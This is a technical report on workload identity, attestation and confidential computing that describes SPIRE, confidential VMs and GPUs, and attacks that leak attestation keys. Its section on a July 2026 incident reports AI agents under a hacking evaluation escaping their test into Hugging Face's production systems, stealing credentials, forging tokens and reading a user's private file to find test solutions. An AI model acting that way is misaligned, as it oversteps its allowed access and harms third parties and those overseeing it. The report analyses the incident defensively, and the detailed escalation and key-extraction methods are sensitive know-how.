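An agent can obtain only the identities on its list, whereas the SPIRE server can create any identity in its trust domain. In *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part Two)*, Cappos, Gilman and colleagues (2020) ranked possible attacks on SPIRE. Each participant scored how harmful an attack would be and how likely an attacker was to have the abilities it required, and the team multiplied the two median scores.

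Nine of the ten highest-scoring attacks needed no ability beyond what the design already gives the attacker. The other attack overloads the server with requests, and simple rate limits deal with it. In the top four, the attacker is the server, which can steal or misrepresent identities because it holds the root signing key. The scores are the judgements of a small group that included SPIRE's developers, so they are better evidence of what worried the designers than of how often such attacks occur.

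Protecting the signing key in separate hardware would not solve the main problem. Cappos and colleagues point out that an intruder on the server doesn't need to steal the key while the server can still request signatures. They considered requiring several machines to cooperate on each signature but decided that the added complexity outweighed the benefit.

Operators of large clusters often run several SPIRE servers to share the load and survive failures. Every server can sign any identity in the trust domain, so each additional server gives an attacker another target. The servers also share a database, and Vega warns that an attacker who compromises it could register new workloads or add keys to the trust bundle.

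In the example cluster, the location of the SPIRE server matters more than the choice of parents. If it runs on the captured inference server, the intruder can sign certificates for all seven workloads and for names the operator never registered. The operator would then have to replace the signing key and reissue every SVID, since shutting down one node would leave the forged certificates valid. SPIFFE's book strongly recommends running the server on different hardware from the workloads it serves, and suggests a separate Kubernetes cluster as one option.

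The operator can limit the damage further by putting the training job and the inference services in separate trust domains. The storage service would hold both trust bundles and check each SVID only against the keys of the domain named in it, so an intruder who took over the inference domain's server could not sign a valid certificate for the training job. The operator would have to run and protect a second SPIRE server and keep it off any machine reachable from the first.

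## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

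The models worked as agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out its own actions. They entered through flaws in software that processes datasets, then mostly used credentials that Hugging Face's systems accepted as valid. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an outside commentary, also concludes that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run code. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, the agents went from one pod to administrator access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

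Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises it with times, and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) goes through it credential by credential. Both main accounts come from companies involved in the incident, but they support each other on the credentials. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

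### The node's cloud credentials

The agents first took the node's temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service, which pods could reach. These credentials identified only the node's role. Hugging Face ran the cluster on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, where a node proves its identity to the API server with its AWS role. Anyone who had the credentials could therefore send requests to the API server as that node.

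The credentials gave little access when used directly. OpenAI reports that one agent could read information about the node and its own pod, but the API server refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets. The limits on what a node may read seem to have worked here.

The agents gained more access by requesting tokens for the service accounts of a storage driver, a program that connects pods to their disks. According to trackr.live, these tokens lasted 24 hours, and the driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents used that permission to start a pod with privileged access to its host, gained root access on the node and spread to eleven nodes. Kubernetes normally lets a node request tokens only for pods assigned to it, so the driver was presumably running on the captured node, since storage drivers often run on every node. Speakers at KubeCon had warned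 about this escalation in 2024.

The driver's permissions were not limited to its own node. A shorter-lived credential would have made little difference, because the agents used the permission immediately. By default, Kubernetes 1.33 and later restrict the audiences a node may request, but trackr.live argues that this probably would not have helped either. The restriction doesn't limit which service account the node may request a token for, and almost every pod already has a token meant for the API server.

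### One connector credential for several clusters

The agents then read a credential for a connector in the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its Kubernetes clusters. OpenAI states that they used a compromised worker's service account token to read it from a cluster secret.

The credential belonged to an account that several clusters accepted. According to noze, a provisioning error had put that account in system:masters, the Kubernetes group whose members can do anything in a cluster. In Hugging Face's timeline, the theft took effect at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, and trackr.live quotes the company as saying that the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second.

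OpenAI gives a larger number, about 54 Kubernetes destinations, but that is how many the access tool listed, not how many clusters the agents controlled. According to the report, the agents first used the credential for a read-only inventory, with administrator-equivalent access, and created pods in two connected clusters early the next day. Together the accounts establish administrator access in more than one cluster, but not in all 54.

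Either a separate connector credential for each cluster or narrower rights on the shared one would have reduced the damage. With separate credentials, the stolen one would have opened only one cluster, even with full administrator rights. With narrower rights, the shared credential would still have worked in every cluster, but the agents would have had only those rights in each. Expiry would have mattered much less, because the agents needed the credential only briefly, to look for other credentials.

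### The token-signing key

Hugging Face's systems signed identity tokens with a private issuer key stored in a Kubernetes secret. Nothing tied the key to a machine or program. The agents copied it and used it to forge tokens. OpenAI reports that on 12 July an agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The agent was running in another company's cloud, which shows that the key worked outside Hugging Face's network.

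An attacker who steals an issuer key can bypass the protections that limit a stolen token, because those protections are claims inside the token that services trust only because of its signature. The attacker can give each forged token a new expiry time and name whichever service will receive it as the audience. Proof of possession also fails if the token specifies which key its presenter must hold, because the attacker can create a key pair, put the public key in the token and answer the service's challenge with the private key. If a token has to name an existing pod, the attacker can copy the name of a real one.

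The issuer also has no record of forged tokens, because it never received a request for them. Services that accept them may log their use, but the entries can look like those of genuine tokens.

A service can still reject a forged token if it checks something the forger cannot change, such as its own list of permissions. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face established only that the forged tokens worked on the services the agents targeted. Other services that trusted the same key might have rejected them.

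Encrypting the secret on disk would not have prevented the theft, because the API server decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it, and the agents had that permission. trackr.live attributes the read to the agents' administrator rights, which is plausible, but other stolen tokens may also have allowed it.

Replacing the key takes effect gradually, because each service caches the public keys it accepts and will accept forged tokens until that cache is updated. If an operator removes a stolen key at noon, a service that refreshes hourly may accept forgeries until 13:00, and one that refreshes daily may accept them until noon the next day. According to trackr.live, a token's expiry can end this exposure sooner. That applies only to tokens the intruder has already made, since an intruder who still has the key can sign new ones until the last service drops it.

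The agents stole a second issuer key, which belonged to OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI dates the theft to 13 July. Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation, based on a different model, found the key material where the earlier agents had left it and used it to forge a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI notes that the later agents did not need a permanent foothold because they could make new administrator credentials whenever they wanted.

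### Keeping the signing key in hardware

An operator can keep an issuer key in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key but does not release it, or in a cloud key-management service with the same restriction. Programs send the module or service the text of a token and receive a signature, so an intruder who reads every secret in the cluster does not get the issuer key.

An intruder who controls the program that issues tokens may still be able to request signatures, as with the SPIRE server's key. trackr.live also points out this limit. But each request can leave a record in the key service's log, and the intruder can't make any more tokens once the operator withdraws the program's permission to sign.

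trackr.live recommends putting a separate signing service in front of the key to limit what the intruder can get signed. The service would check the issuer, subject, audience and lifetime of every token, limit the rate of requests and keep its own log. It would block a token that lasts a year or names a service the issuer never deals with. It might not have blocked the token that opened the 731 MB file, because the issuer may have to produce tokens for users' accounts. The signing service also needs to run outside the cluster whose tokens it signs, or a cluster administrator can change its rules.

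These protections have drawbacks. Every signature becomes a network request, so the operator can't issue tokens when the key service is down or the request quota runs out. Amazon's key service accepts at most 4,096 bytes per signing request, which a token with a long list of group memberships could exceed. Most token libraries also expect a private key on the same machine, so developers have to adapt them. But Amazon's service now supports the signature scheme Hugging Face's key used, so a company in the same position would not have to change its token format.

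### The reusable network key

Hugging Face's machines communicate over a private network run with the commercial product Tailscale. A new machine joins by presenting an authentication key. The agents found one such key among 136 credentials in a single Kubernetes secret. The key was for continuous integration (CI) machines, which automatically build and test code, and any machine that presented it received the network access of a CI machine.

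According to Tailscale, the agents copied the key to outside computers and used it to enrol 181 machines over several days. NetFoundry's *Hugging Face Breach* says this took a few hours, and noze says 181 is the number of enrolled devices the agents could reach. Tailscale runs the service that enrols machines, so its account is probably the most reliable on this point. NetFoundry, which sells a competing product, also says the key never expired, while Tailscale says only that it was long-lived.

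The accounts agree that the key was reusable and that nothing tied it to a device or a workload. A SPIRE join token is just as easy to copy but works only once, so it could have admitted one outside machine at most. The stolen key also had consequences beyond the network, since OpenAI reports that the agents used Hugging Face's network credentials to get past the network-level protection around its code repositories.

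Tailscale says that nobody exploited a flaw in its software, but accepts that a security product should have prevented this. It argues that the key did not need to exist, because customers can use workload identity federation, which lets a CI machine join with a short-lived credential from its cloud provider. Tailscale acknowledges that this would not have protected the other 135 credentials.

The effect of federation would have depended on the rule for joining. A captured dataset worker's credentials would have satisfied a rule that admitted any machine in Hugging Face's cloud account, but not one that admitted only the identity of the CI system. The stricter rule would still have admitted an intruder who controlled a CI job, and OpenAI reports that the agents started one in a Hugging Face repository on 13 July. Federation would therefore probably have prevented the enrolments of 11 and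 12 July, but the case for 13 July is weaker.

For the rest of the 136 credentials, Tailscale suggests a vault that issues short-lived credentials on demand, or a proxy that adds the credential to each request so that programs never have it. Tailscale sells such a proxy and claims that full deployment would have kept the agents from reading the keys. As with a signing service, an intruder on a server allowed to use the proxy could still send requests through it.

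### Credentials that opened less

The agents found a database password with no expiry date in a program's environment variables. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, they logged in with it six minutes after gaining root access to a node. The password gave them access to an internal database that supports Hugging Face's dataset service, but it led no further. The company's logs show no changes to the data and no bulk copying.

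A credential for a GitHub application allowed the agents to write to a small number of internal code repositories, and they used it to propose a change. According to trackr.live, a policy on what the build system may run blocked harmful edits to its scripts. The change never reached a released product. The credential was valid and had write permission, but a later check didn't rely on either.

noze's summary of the timeline lists five datasets with solutions to hacking tests as the confirmed customer content the agents reached. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or software packages it distributes.

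### The repairs

Hugging Face reported that it had fixed the flaws in its dataset software, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and revoked and rotated the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened its clusters' admission controls. Rotating credentials alone would not have been enough while the agents had root on eleven nodes.

Hugging Face also blocked pods from reaching the metadata service, as noze notes, so an intruder confined to a pod can no longer take the agents' first step. Stricter admission controls prevent the next step if they reject pods with privileged access to the host. The equivalent fix for the connector is a separate credential for each cluster, none of them in system:masters.

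### What device attestation would have stopped

Suppose Hugging Face had required a TPM quote from every server and a key from its own list of enrolled chips. The probable effects below are inferences from the steps the companies reported.

| Step | What the check would have found | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Using the node's credentials on the captured node | An enrolled server with approved boot software | None |
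| Starting a privileged pod with the storage driver's token | The same server, with a token that allowed the request | None |
| Using the connector credential | An enrolled server, if the request came from the captured node | Stops only requests from outside machines |
| Downloading a user's file with a forged token | A machine that Hugging Face had never enrolled | None, if users can download files from their own computers |
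| Joining outside machines to the private network | No enrolled chip | Stops it |
| Joining the captured node to the private network | An enrolled server | Stops it only if the list for CI machines leaves that server out |

The clearest benefit is in the fifth row. NetFoundry, which has a commercial interest, also argues for single-use enrolment with attestation, and the evidence supports it on this point. The last row limits that benefit. According to noze, the agents joined the compromised node itself to the network at 21:23 UTC on 11 July, before they used the key from outside. An attested network would have forced them to work through Hugging Face's own servers, where the company could have cut them off by rebuilding the nodes.

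Tailscale can protect a machine's key after enrolment by storing it in a TPM, but it turned this off by default on Linux and Windows after some customers' hardware caused problems. As Tailscale acknowledges, the setting would not have mattered here, because the agents did not need to steal an existing machine's key. They had a credential that let them enrol new machines, each with its own key.

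## Confidential virtual machines and GPUs: secrets released only to measured software

With the credentials described so far, an intruder who has root on a server can use the identity of every service that runs there. A confidential virtual machine (VM) can prevent this, because a key service can check a signed report of the VM's software and then release a secret straight into memory that the host can't read.

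### How the processor keeps the host out

The two main technologies for running confidential virtual machines on servers are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts whatever the machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. The hypervisor and the server's administrators see only encrypted data.

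This protection ends where data leaves the processor and the private memory. Network cards and disks cannot read that memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the data, for example with TLS, then puts it in a shared buffer for the device to copy.

The host still creates the virtual machine and chooses its image, firmware and devices. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about generative models, therefore treats a new virtual machine as untrusted until it produces signed evidence of its contents.

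In TDX, this evidence contains a hash of the machine's initial memory, which mostly means its firmware. It also contains four registers that later boot stages extend, much as in a TPM, a hash of Intel's own TDX software, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill as it likes. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's test of TDX on Google Cloud, describes how the evidence gets its signature:

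1. The virtual machine asks the processor for a report, which only components on the same server can check.
2. It passes the report to a quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs outside the virtual machine in a protected area of the same processor.
3. The quoting enclave signs the contents with an attestation key. The result is a quote, which anyone can check.
4. Certificates connect the attestation key to the particular processor and end in Intel's root certificate.

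On AMD servers, a security processor inside the chip signs the report directly, so there is no quoting enclave. Verifiers can otherwise handle AMD and Intel reports in much the same way. *C8s* and *EnclaveX* (2026), another design for confidential AI services, support both platforms.

CENSUS also tested whether an outsider can predict the measurements. For a custom Ubuntu image, it calculated the exact value of one boot register. It also reproduced the firmware hash with a tool from Google, although part of that firmware's source remains closed. An operator can therefore confirm that the machine started Google's expected firmware but cannot inspect everything that firmware does.

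According to CENSUS, Intel holds the private keys needed to certify attestation keys, so clients should check the measurements themselves. Checking them is sensible, but it would not help if someone misused Intel's keys, because a forger could write the approved measurements into a false quote.

### Attested key release

Suppose that an inference service in the example cluster runs in a confidential virtual machine, and that the storage service holds its model's weights in encrypted form. A key service releases the decryption key as follows:

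1. The operator gives the verifier the measurements of the approved image.
2. The virtual machine boots, and a program inside it creates a new key pair in private memory.
3. The program gets a nonce from the verifier. It hashes the nonce together with the new public key, places the hash in the 64-byte field and requests a quote.
4. The verifier checks the quote's signature and certificates, and recomputes the hash to confirm the nonce and the public key.
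5. The verifier applies its policy to the measurements and to the state of the processor.
6. If everything passes, the key service encrypts the weights key to the public key from step 3.
7. The program decrypts the weights key inside private memory and loads the model.

The public key in the quote defeats the cuckoo attack on this exchange. If an altered machine forwards the nonce to a clean one, the quote contains the clean machine's public key, so the altered machine cannot decrypt the reply.

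The same procedure can give a service an identity. In step 6, a certificate authority signs a certificate that contains the service's name and the new public key. The matching private key has never left the virtual machine.

A verifier has less to keep track of with a confidential virtual machine than with a TPM. The virtual machine's measurements cover only its own software, so an update to the host's kernel does not change them.

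The policy in step 5 has to check more than the hash. TDX has a debug mode that lets the host read the virtual machine's memory, so the verifier must check that this mode is off. It must also decide whether to accept a processor that lacks recent security fixes. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a common format for verification results in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The draft includes an illustrative sample in which the overall verdict is positive, although the TDX section marks the processor as out of date and lists two Intel security advisories. A key service that read only the overall verdict would release secrets to that machine. The sample result is also valid for eight hours, during which an operator could learn of a serious flaw.

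### NVIDIA's GPU attestation

AI services run mostly on GPUs, which need the weights and users' data in readable form while they compute. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the H100. In this mode, the driver in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, and the GPU closes its memory and most of its control registers to the host. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's exposed register space in confidential mode, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do.

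*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, reports that the H100's confidential mode leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted and its direct links to other GPUs (NVLink) unprotected. Some accounts, including *C8s*, state that confidential mode does encrypt the memory. The newer B100 encrypts both the memory and the links. The memory sits inside the GPU's package, so reading it directly would take a difficult physical attack, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

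GPU attestation resembles the DICE scheme. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Gu and colleagues describe how a verifier inside the virtual machine then checks the GPU:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
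2. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
3. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions.
4. It compares the records with the lists. If they match, the user can switch the GPU into the state in which it accepts work.

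NVIDIA also runs a Remote Attestation Service that makes these comparisons for others. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, forwards GPU evidence to it. Intel (2026) warns that if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error and no token, even if the processor's evidence is good. Customers can install a local verifier, but it still gets reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. An outage at NVIDIA could therefore stop a healthy inference server from getting its model key after a restart.

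### Tying the two reports together

A valid processor report and a valid GPU report do not prove that the two chips are in the same server. A malicious host could connect the virtual machine to a GPU in ordinary mode and answer the request for a GPU report with one from a genuine GPU running in confidential mode elsewhere. If the key service checked the two reports separately, and the software in the virtual machine did not notice the switch, the weights would end up on a GPU whose memory the host can read.

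Intel recommends composite attestation, in which one token covers both the CPU and the GPU, and describes GPU-only attestation as incomplete. But its client collects the CPU and GPU evidence independently. Using the same nonce for both would show that the evidence is recent, but not that it came from one machine, because two machines can answer the same nonce.

A stronger method puts the GPU's report, or a hash of it, into the 64-byte field of the processor's quote, so that the processor's signature covers both. This works because the program that collects the GPU's report is part of the virtual machine's measured software. The verifier can therefore identify the program and expect it to get the report directly from the connected GPU, not from a file supplied by the host. If the program has a flaw, the link between the reports provides little assurance.

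The format proposed by Kostal and colleagues has a field, set to true, false or unknown, that records whether the verifier could prove that all the components belong together. Under the format's rule, a key service should release a secret only if every component is trustworthy and bound to the others. Hosts must not add a GPU to a running machine, because the result describes the machine only as it was when the verifier's evidence was collected.

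The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. Services that split one large model across several GPUs do share it this way, so the profile as written does not fit them.

### A deployed design: rented servers from unknown owners

Targon, a cloud service run by the company Manifold Labs, rents out servers that belong to anonymous hardware providers. A provider has physical control of the server and may be hostile. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe how the service, which is in production, protects customers' work:

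1. Targon copies a standard Ubuntu image and encrypts it with a random key that it uses for no other machine. It calculates the measurements that the image should produce and stores them with the key in a key broker.
2. The provider downloads the image and starts it as a TDX virtual machine. A small program in the boot files requests a quote and sends it to the broker, which has Intel's Trust Authority check it.
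3. If the measurements match, the broker releases the disk key in a form that only this virtual machine can use. The program unlocks the disk and the boot continues.
4. The broker records the network address from which the first successful request came. It refuses any later request for that machine from a different address.
5. About every 72 minutes, a validator, one of several independent parties that check the network, sends the machine a new nonce. The machine collects reports from its GPUs, puts them in the user-data field of a new quote and returns it. The field is so small that it presumably holds a hash of the reports.
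6. The broker checks the quote, the measurements and the GPU evidence. A machine that passes stays in the pool to which Kubernetes assigns work, and one that fails goes offline.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disk key released only after attestation | The provider reading the disk or booting an altered kernel | Flaws in the approved image |
| GPU reports inside the quote | The provider passing off another machine's GPU as its own | Errors in the program that collects the reports |
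| New nonce each time | Replay of an old quote | Relay of the request to another machine |
| Repeated attestation | A machine staying in the pool after it stops meeting the requirements | Up to 72 minutes between checks, and break-ins that change no measurement |
| Fixed network address | Use of a copied disk from a different address | Use of a copied disk from the same address |

Repeated attestation gives 20 checks a day, but each one covers the same boot measurements. This makes the checks more useful against a provider who removes a GPU or switches it out of confidential mode than against an intruder in a running program.

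Patidar and colleagues list the components that customers must trust: Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware and attestation services, and standard cryptography. The list omits Targon, even though Targon builds the images and its broker stores the disk keys and makes the final decision on releasing them. The paper leaves independent verification by customers to future work. It reports no attempts to attack the system, so its claims rest on the design.

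### What the address binding is worth

A network address shows the broker where a connection appears to come from, and in this system the provider controls that place. Servers behind one router often share a public address, so a provider could copy the encrypted disk to a second TDX server on the same network and the broker would see the address it expects. The provider could also move the disk to another site and route its traffic back through the original connection. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers a related attack, in which the host forwards attestation requests to a separate, honest machine, the main threat to proving a virtual machine's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's evidence does not cover a machine's physical location, so it does not help either.

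Moving the machine does not by itself expose any data, because the copy boots only the approved software, in encrypted memory. The move matters if the second server has a weakness that the first lacks, such as an extracted attestation key. The provider could also run two copies at once or restore an old copy of the disk.

The binding does work against an outsider who steals the disk file and has no access to the provider's network. But if the provider's address changes for any reason, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible and the provider has to request a new one.

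The broker could instead tie the virtual machine to its hardware. Kostal and colleagues include an identifier for the physical platform in their TDX claims. If the broker recorded that identifier at the first attestation, a copy on another server would fail the check, but the original would still pass if its network address changed. Patidar and colleagues do not say whether they considered this.

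### The example cluster

Suppose each service copy in the example cluster runs in its own confidential virtual machine, and the operator issues a service's identity only to a virtual machine with that service's approved measurements. The intruder with root on one inference server would then get none of the seven identities, whereas with a TPM key or a Kubernetes token the intruder could have obtained three.

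The intruder cannot read the memory of the three virtual machines. An altered image produces the wrong measurements, so the certificate authority refuses it. The intruder can start another copy of an approved image, and that copy will get its identity, but only the approved program can use it. The intruder might also start an approved image with hostile settings, such as a different address for its logs. A verifier detects this only if it also checks the settings. TDX reports have separate configuration fields for them.

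The number is zero only if the operator has disabled the older ways of obtaining identities. If the storage service still accepts Kubernetes tokens, the intruder can request them as the kubelet and again obtain three identities. The same happens if a SPIRE agent on the host collects the services' keys and passes them into the virtual machines. The operator also needs a separate virtual machine for each service, since pods in the same virtual machine share a kernel.

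Because of hardware limits, each virtual machine in this arrangement needs its own GPU. CENSUS found that confidential machines on Google Cloud in 2025 could not use the mode that divides one GPU among several users, so a small service that needs a tenth of a GPU would take up a whole one.

### What remains possible

An attacker who exploits a flaw in an inference service gets that service's identity and can copy its private key from memory, as with a pod certificate. Encrypting the virtual machine's memory protects it from the host, but not from an attacker who gets in through the service's own interface. Running the services in separate virtual machines still limits the attacker to one identity instead of three, unless they can also break into the other machines.

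Confidential virtual machines and GPUs do not protect against denial of service. Root on the host can shut down a virtual machine, withhold its GPU or block its network traffic. *PAL*M*, Gu and colleagues, and Patidar and colleagues all exclude such attacks from what their designs or the hardware can prevent.

The Trusted Computing Group warns that a hostile host may also infer or influence what happens inside a confidential machine without reading its memory, through side channels (indirect signals such as timing). Gu and colleagues found examples on the path between the processor and an H100. Commands to the GPU were encrypted, but most of the information about them, including their position in the queue, was not. A host could follow the commands' progress and change the queue's pointers to repeat, reorder or skip some. Transfer times also revealed something about the size of the data.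 The team reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining fields and hiding the timing differences. None of these weaknesses exposed weights or keys, so the more serious risk is probably the series of flaws that researchers have found in TDX and SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD fix these through firmware updates, so a verifier has to check the processor's patch level.

### Performance costs

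Published figures for the output a server loses in confidential mode range from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models on one GPU in Google Cloud. In confidential mode, the first word took 21.8% longer to arrive from the smaller model and 27.8% longer from the larger one.

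The paper reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, measured relative to the confidential machine's throughput. Relative to normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper's percentages are the useful ones for deciding how many servers to buy, since an operator would need 17.7% more of them to make up the first loss. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

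Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured newer B200 GPUs and looked for the cause of the slowdown. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field with an interest in low figures, but they also publish the high ones. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One serving program sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Computation on the GPU barely slowed down.

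| Test on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, modified serving software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Eight GPUs, training | About 10–13%, or 24% with a more compact number format |

The modifications bundle commands together and copy results in a separate thread so that the GPU does not have to wait. The second row of the table comes from a much larger model than the first. A fixed delay matters less when each step takes longer, so the modifications may help somewhat less than the table suggests. With eight GPUs, most of the remaining overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between them, which software cannot avoid.

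Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time that attestation adds to startup. Loading a model also takes longer, because all the weights cross the encrypted connection from the processor to the GPU. In one test that connection carried 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 GB per second in normal mode. At those speeds, 140 GB of weights would take 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. The delay matters little for a service that runs for weeks, but more for an operator who starts new copies whenever demand rises.

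The single-server figures are probably too low for the example cluster's training job, whose 60 servers exchange data throughout the run. Large clusters usually let network cards read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data must pass through the processors and encrypted buffers of both the sending and receiving servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. A newer standard, TDISP, would restore the direct path by letting a virtual machine admit a network card into its protected area, but their test system did not yet support it. The six inference services avoid the problem as long as each copy fits on one server.

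## TEE.fail and related attacks: when the attestation key leaks

Attested key release works only if the key that signs a processor's reports stays secret. In autumn 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They used the keys to sign reports for unprotected machines, and standard verification software accepted the reports.

### Attacks on the memory bus

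Servers encrypt the memory of enclaves and confidential virtual machines, but the encrypted data still travels over exposed wires between the processor and the memory modules. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, can record this traffic or interfere with it. Lee, Jung and colleagues attacked enclaves this way in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020). In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported that the earlier work cited an equipment cost of about $170,000, and found that hobbyists could carry out such an attack with second-hand parts.

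Recording the traffic is useful because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can predict some of the values a program writes can build a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data. Intel's older SGX for personal computers changed the ciphertext on every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Server processors also don't check whether data in memory is current, so they accept old values.

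On 30 September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that exploits deterministic encryption. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes and demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. With a forged report, they joined Secret Network's test network and received its secret seed.

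Four weeks later, the group extended the attack to newer memory and to TDX under the name TEE.fail. Each Intel server has a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is certified by Intel and in turn certifies the attestation keys on that machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK from a server that Intel rated fully up to date and used it to certify their own attestation keys, which can sign any SGX or TDX report. One forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

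Better protection for the PCK would not have stopped all of these attacks. The team also took a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine.

Other interposers change what the processor reads. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). According to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, limited access to the motherboard is enough. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) silently discards writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel TDX, the researchers used it to put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and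 forge attestation reports. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

The Xeon generations in the table come from Intel's 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*. The costs are the researchers' own figures or press reports of them.

| Attack | Servers affected | Equipment cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
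| WireTap | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating-system kernel |
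| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software |

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, while the Ritual employee's post estimates about 15 minutes. An attack of either length would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit.

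### Forged AMD reports without opening the server

Three attacks published in 2026 needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one of them, by a team at ETH Zurich. At boot, a security processor inside the chip sets up the table that SEV-SNP uses to record who owns each page of memory. With altered motherboard firmware, the team made this setup fail while the processor reported success. The host could then read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD's threat model, which lists the attackers SEV-SNP should resist, treats that firmware as untrusted. AMD issued updates.

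XCA's *Mior* (September 2026), from the project that also published Fabricked, reached a similar result by diverting the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root seed of the report-signing key from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. AMD derives that key from a chip secret and the firmware version so that a verifier can insist on a patched version. Someone with the root seed can presumably compute the keys for patched versions too, in which case an update would not restore trust in that chip.

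### What one genuine key allows

An attacker who has a leaked Intel key and wants the weights of a model in the example cluster doesn't need a confidential virtual machine. On an ordinary computer, the attacker creates a key pair, writes a report that contains the approved measurements, the nonce and the new public key, and signs it with the leaked key. The key service checks that the signature is valid, that the certificates lead to Intel and that the report lists debug mode as off, then encrypts the weights key to the attacker's public key. The nonce and the public key in the report prevent replay and relaying, but the report's other claims are reliable only if real hardware produced it.

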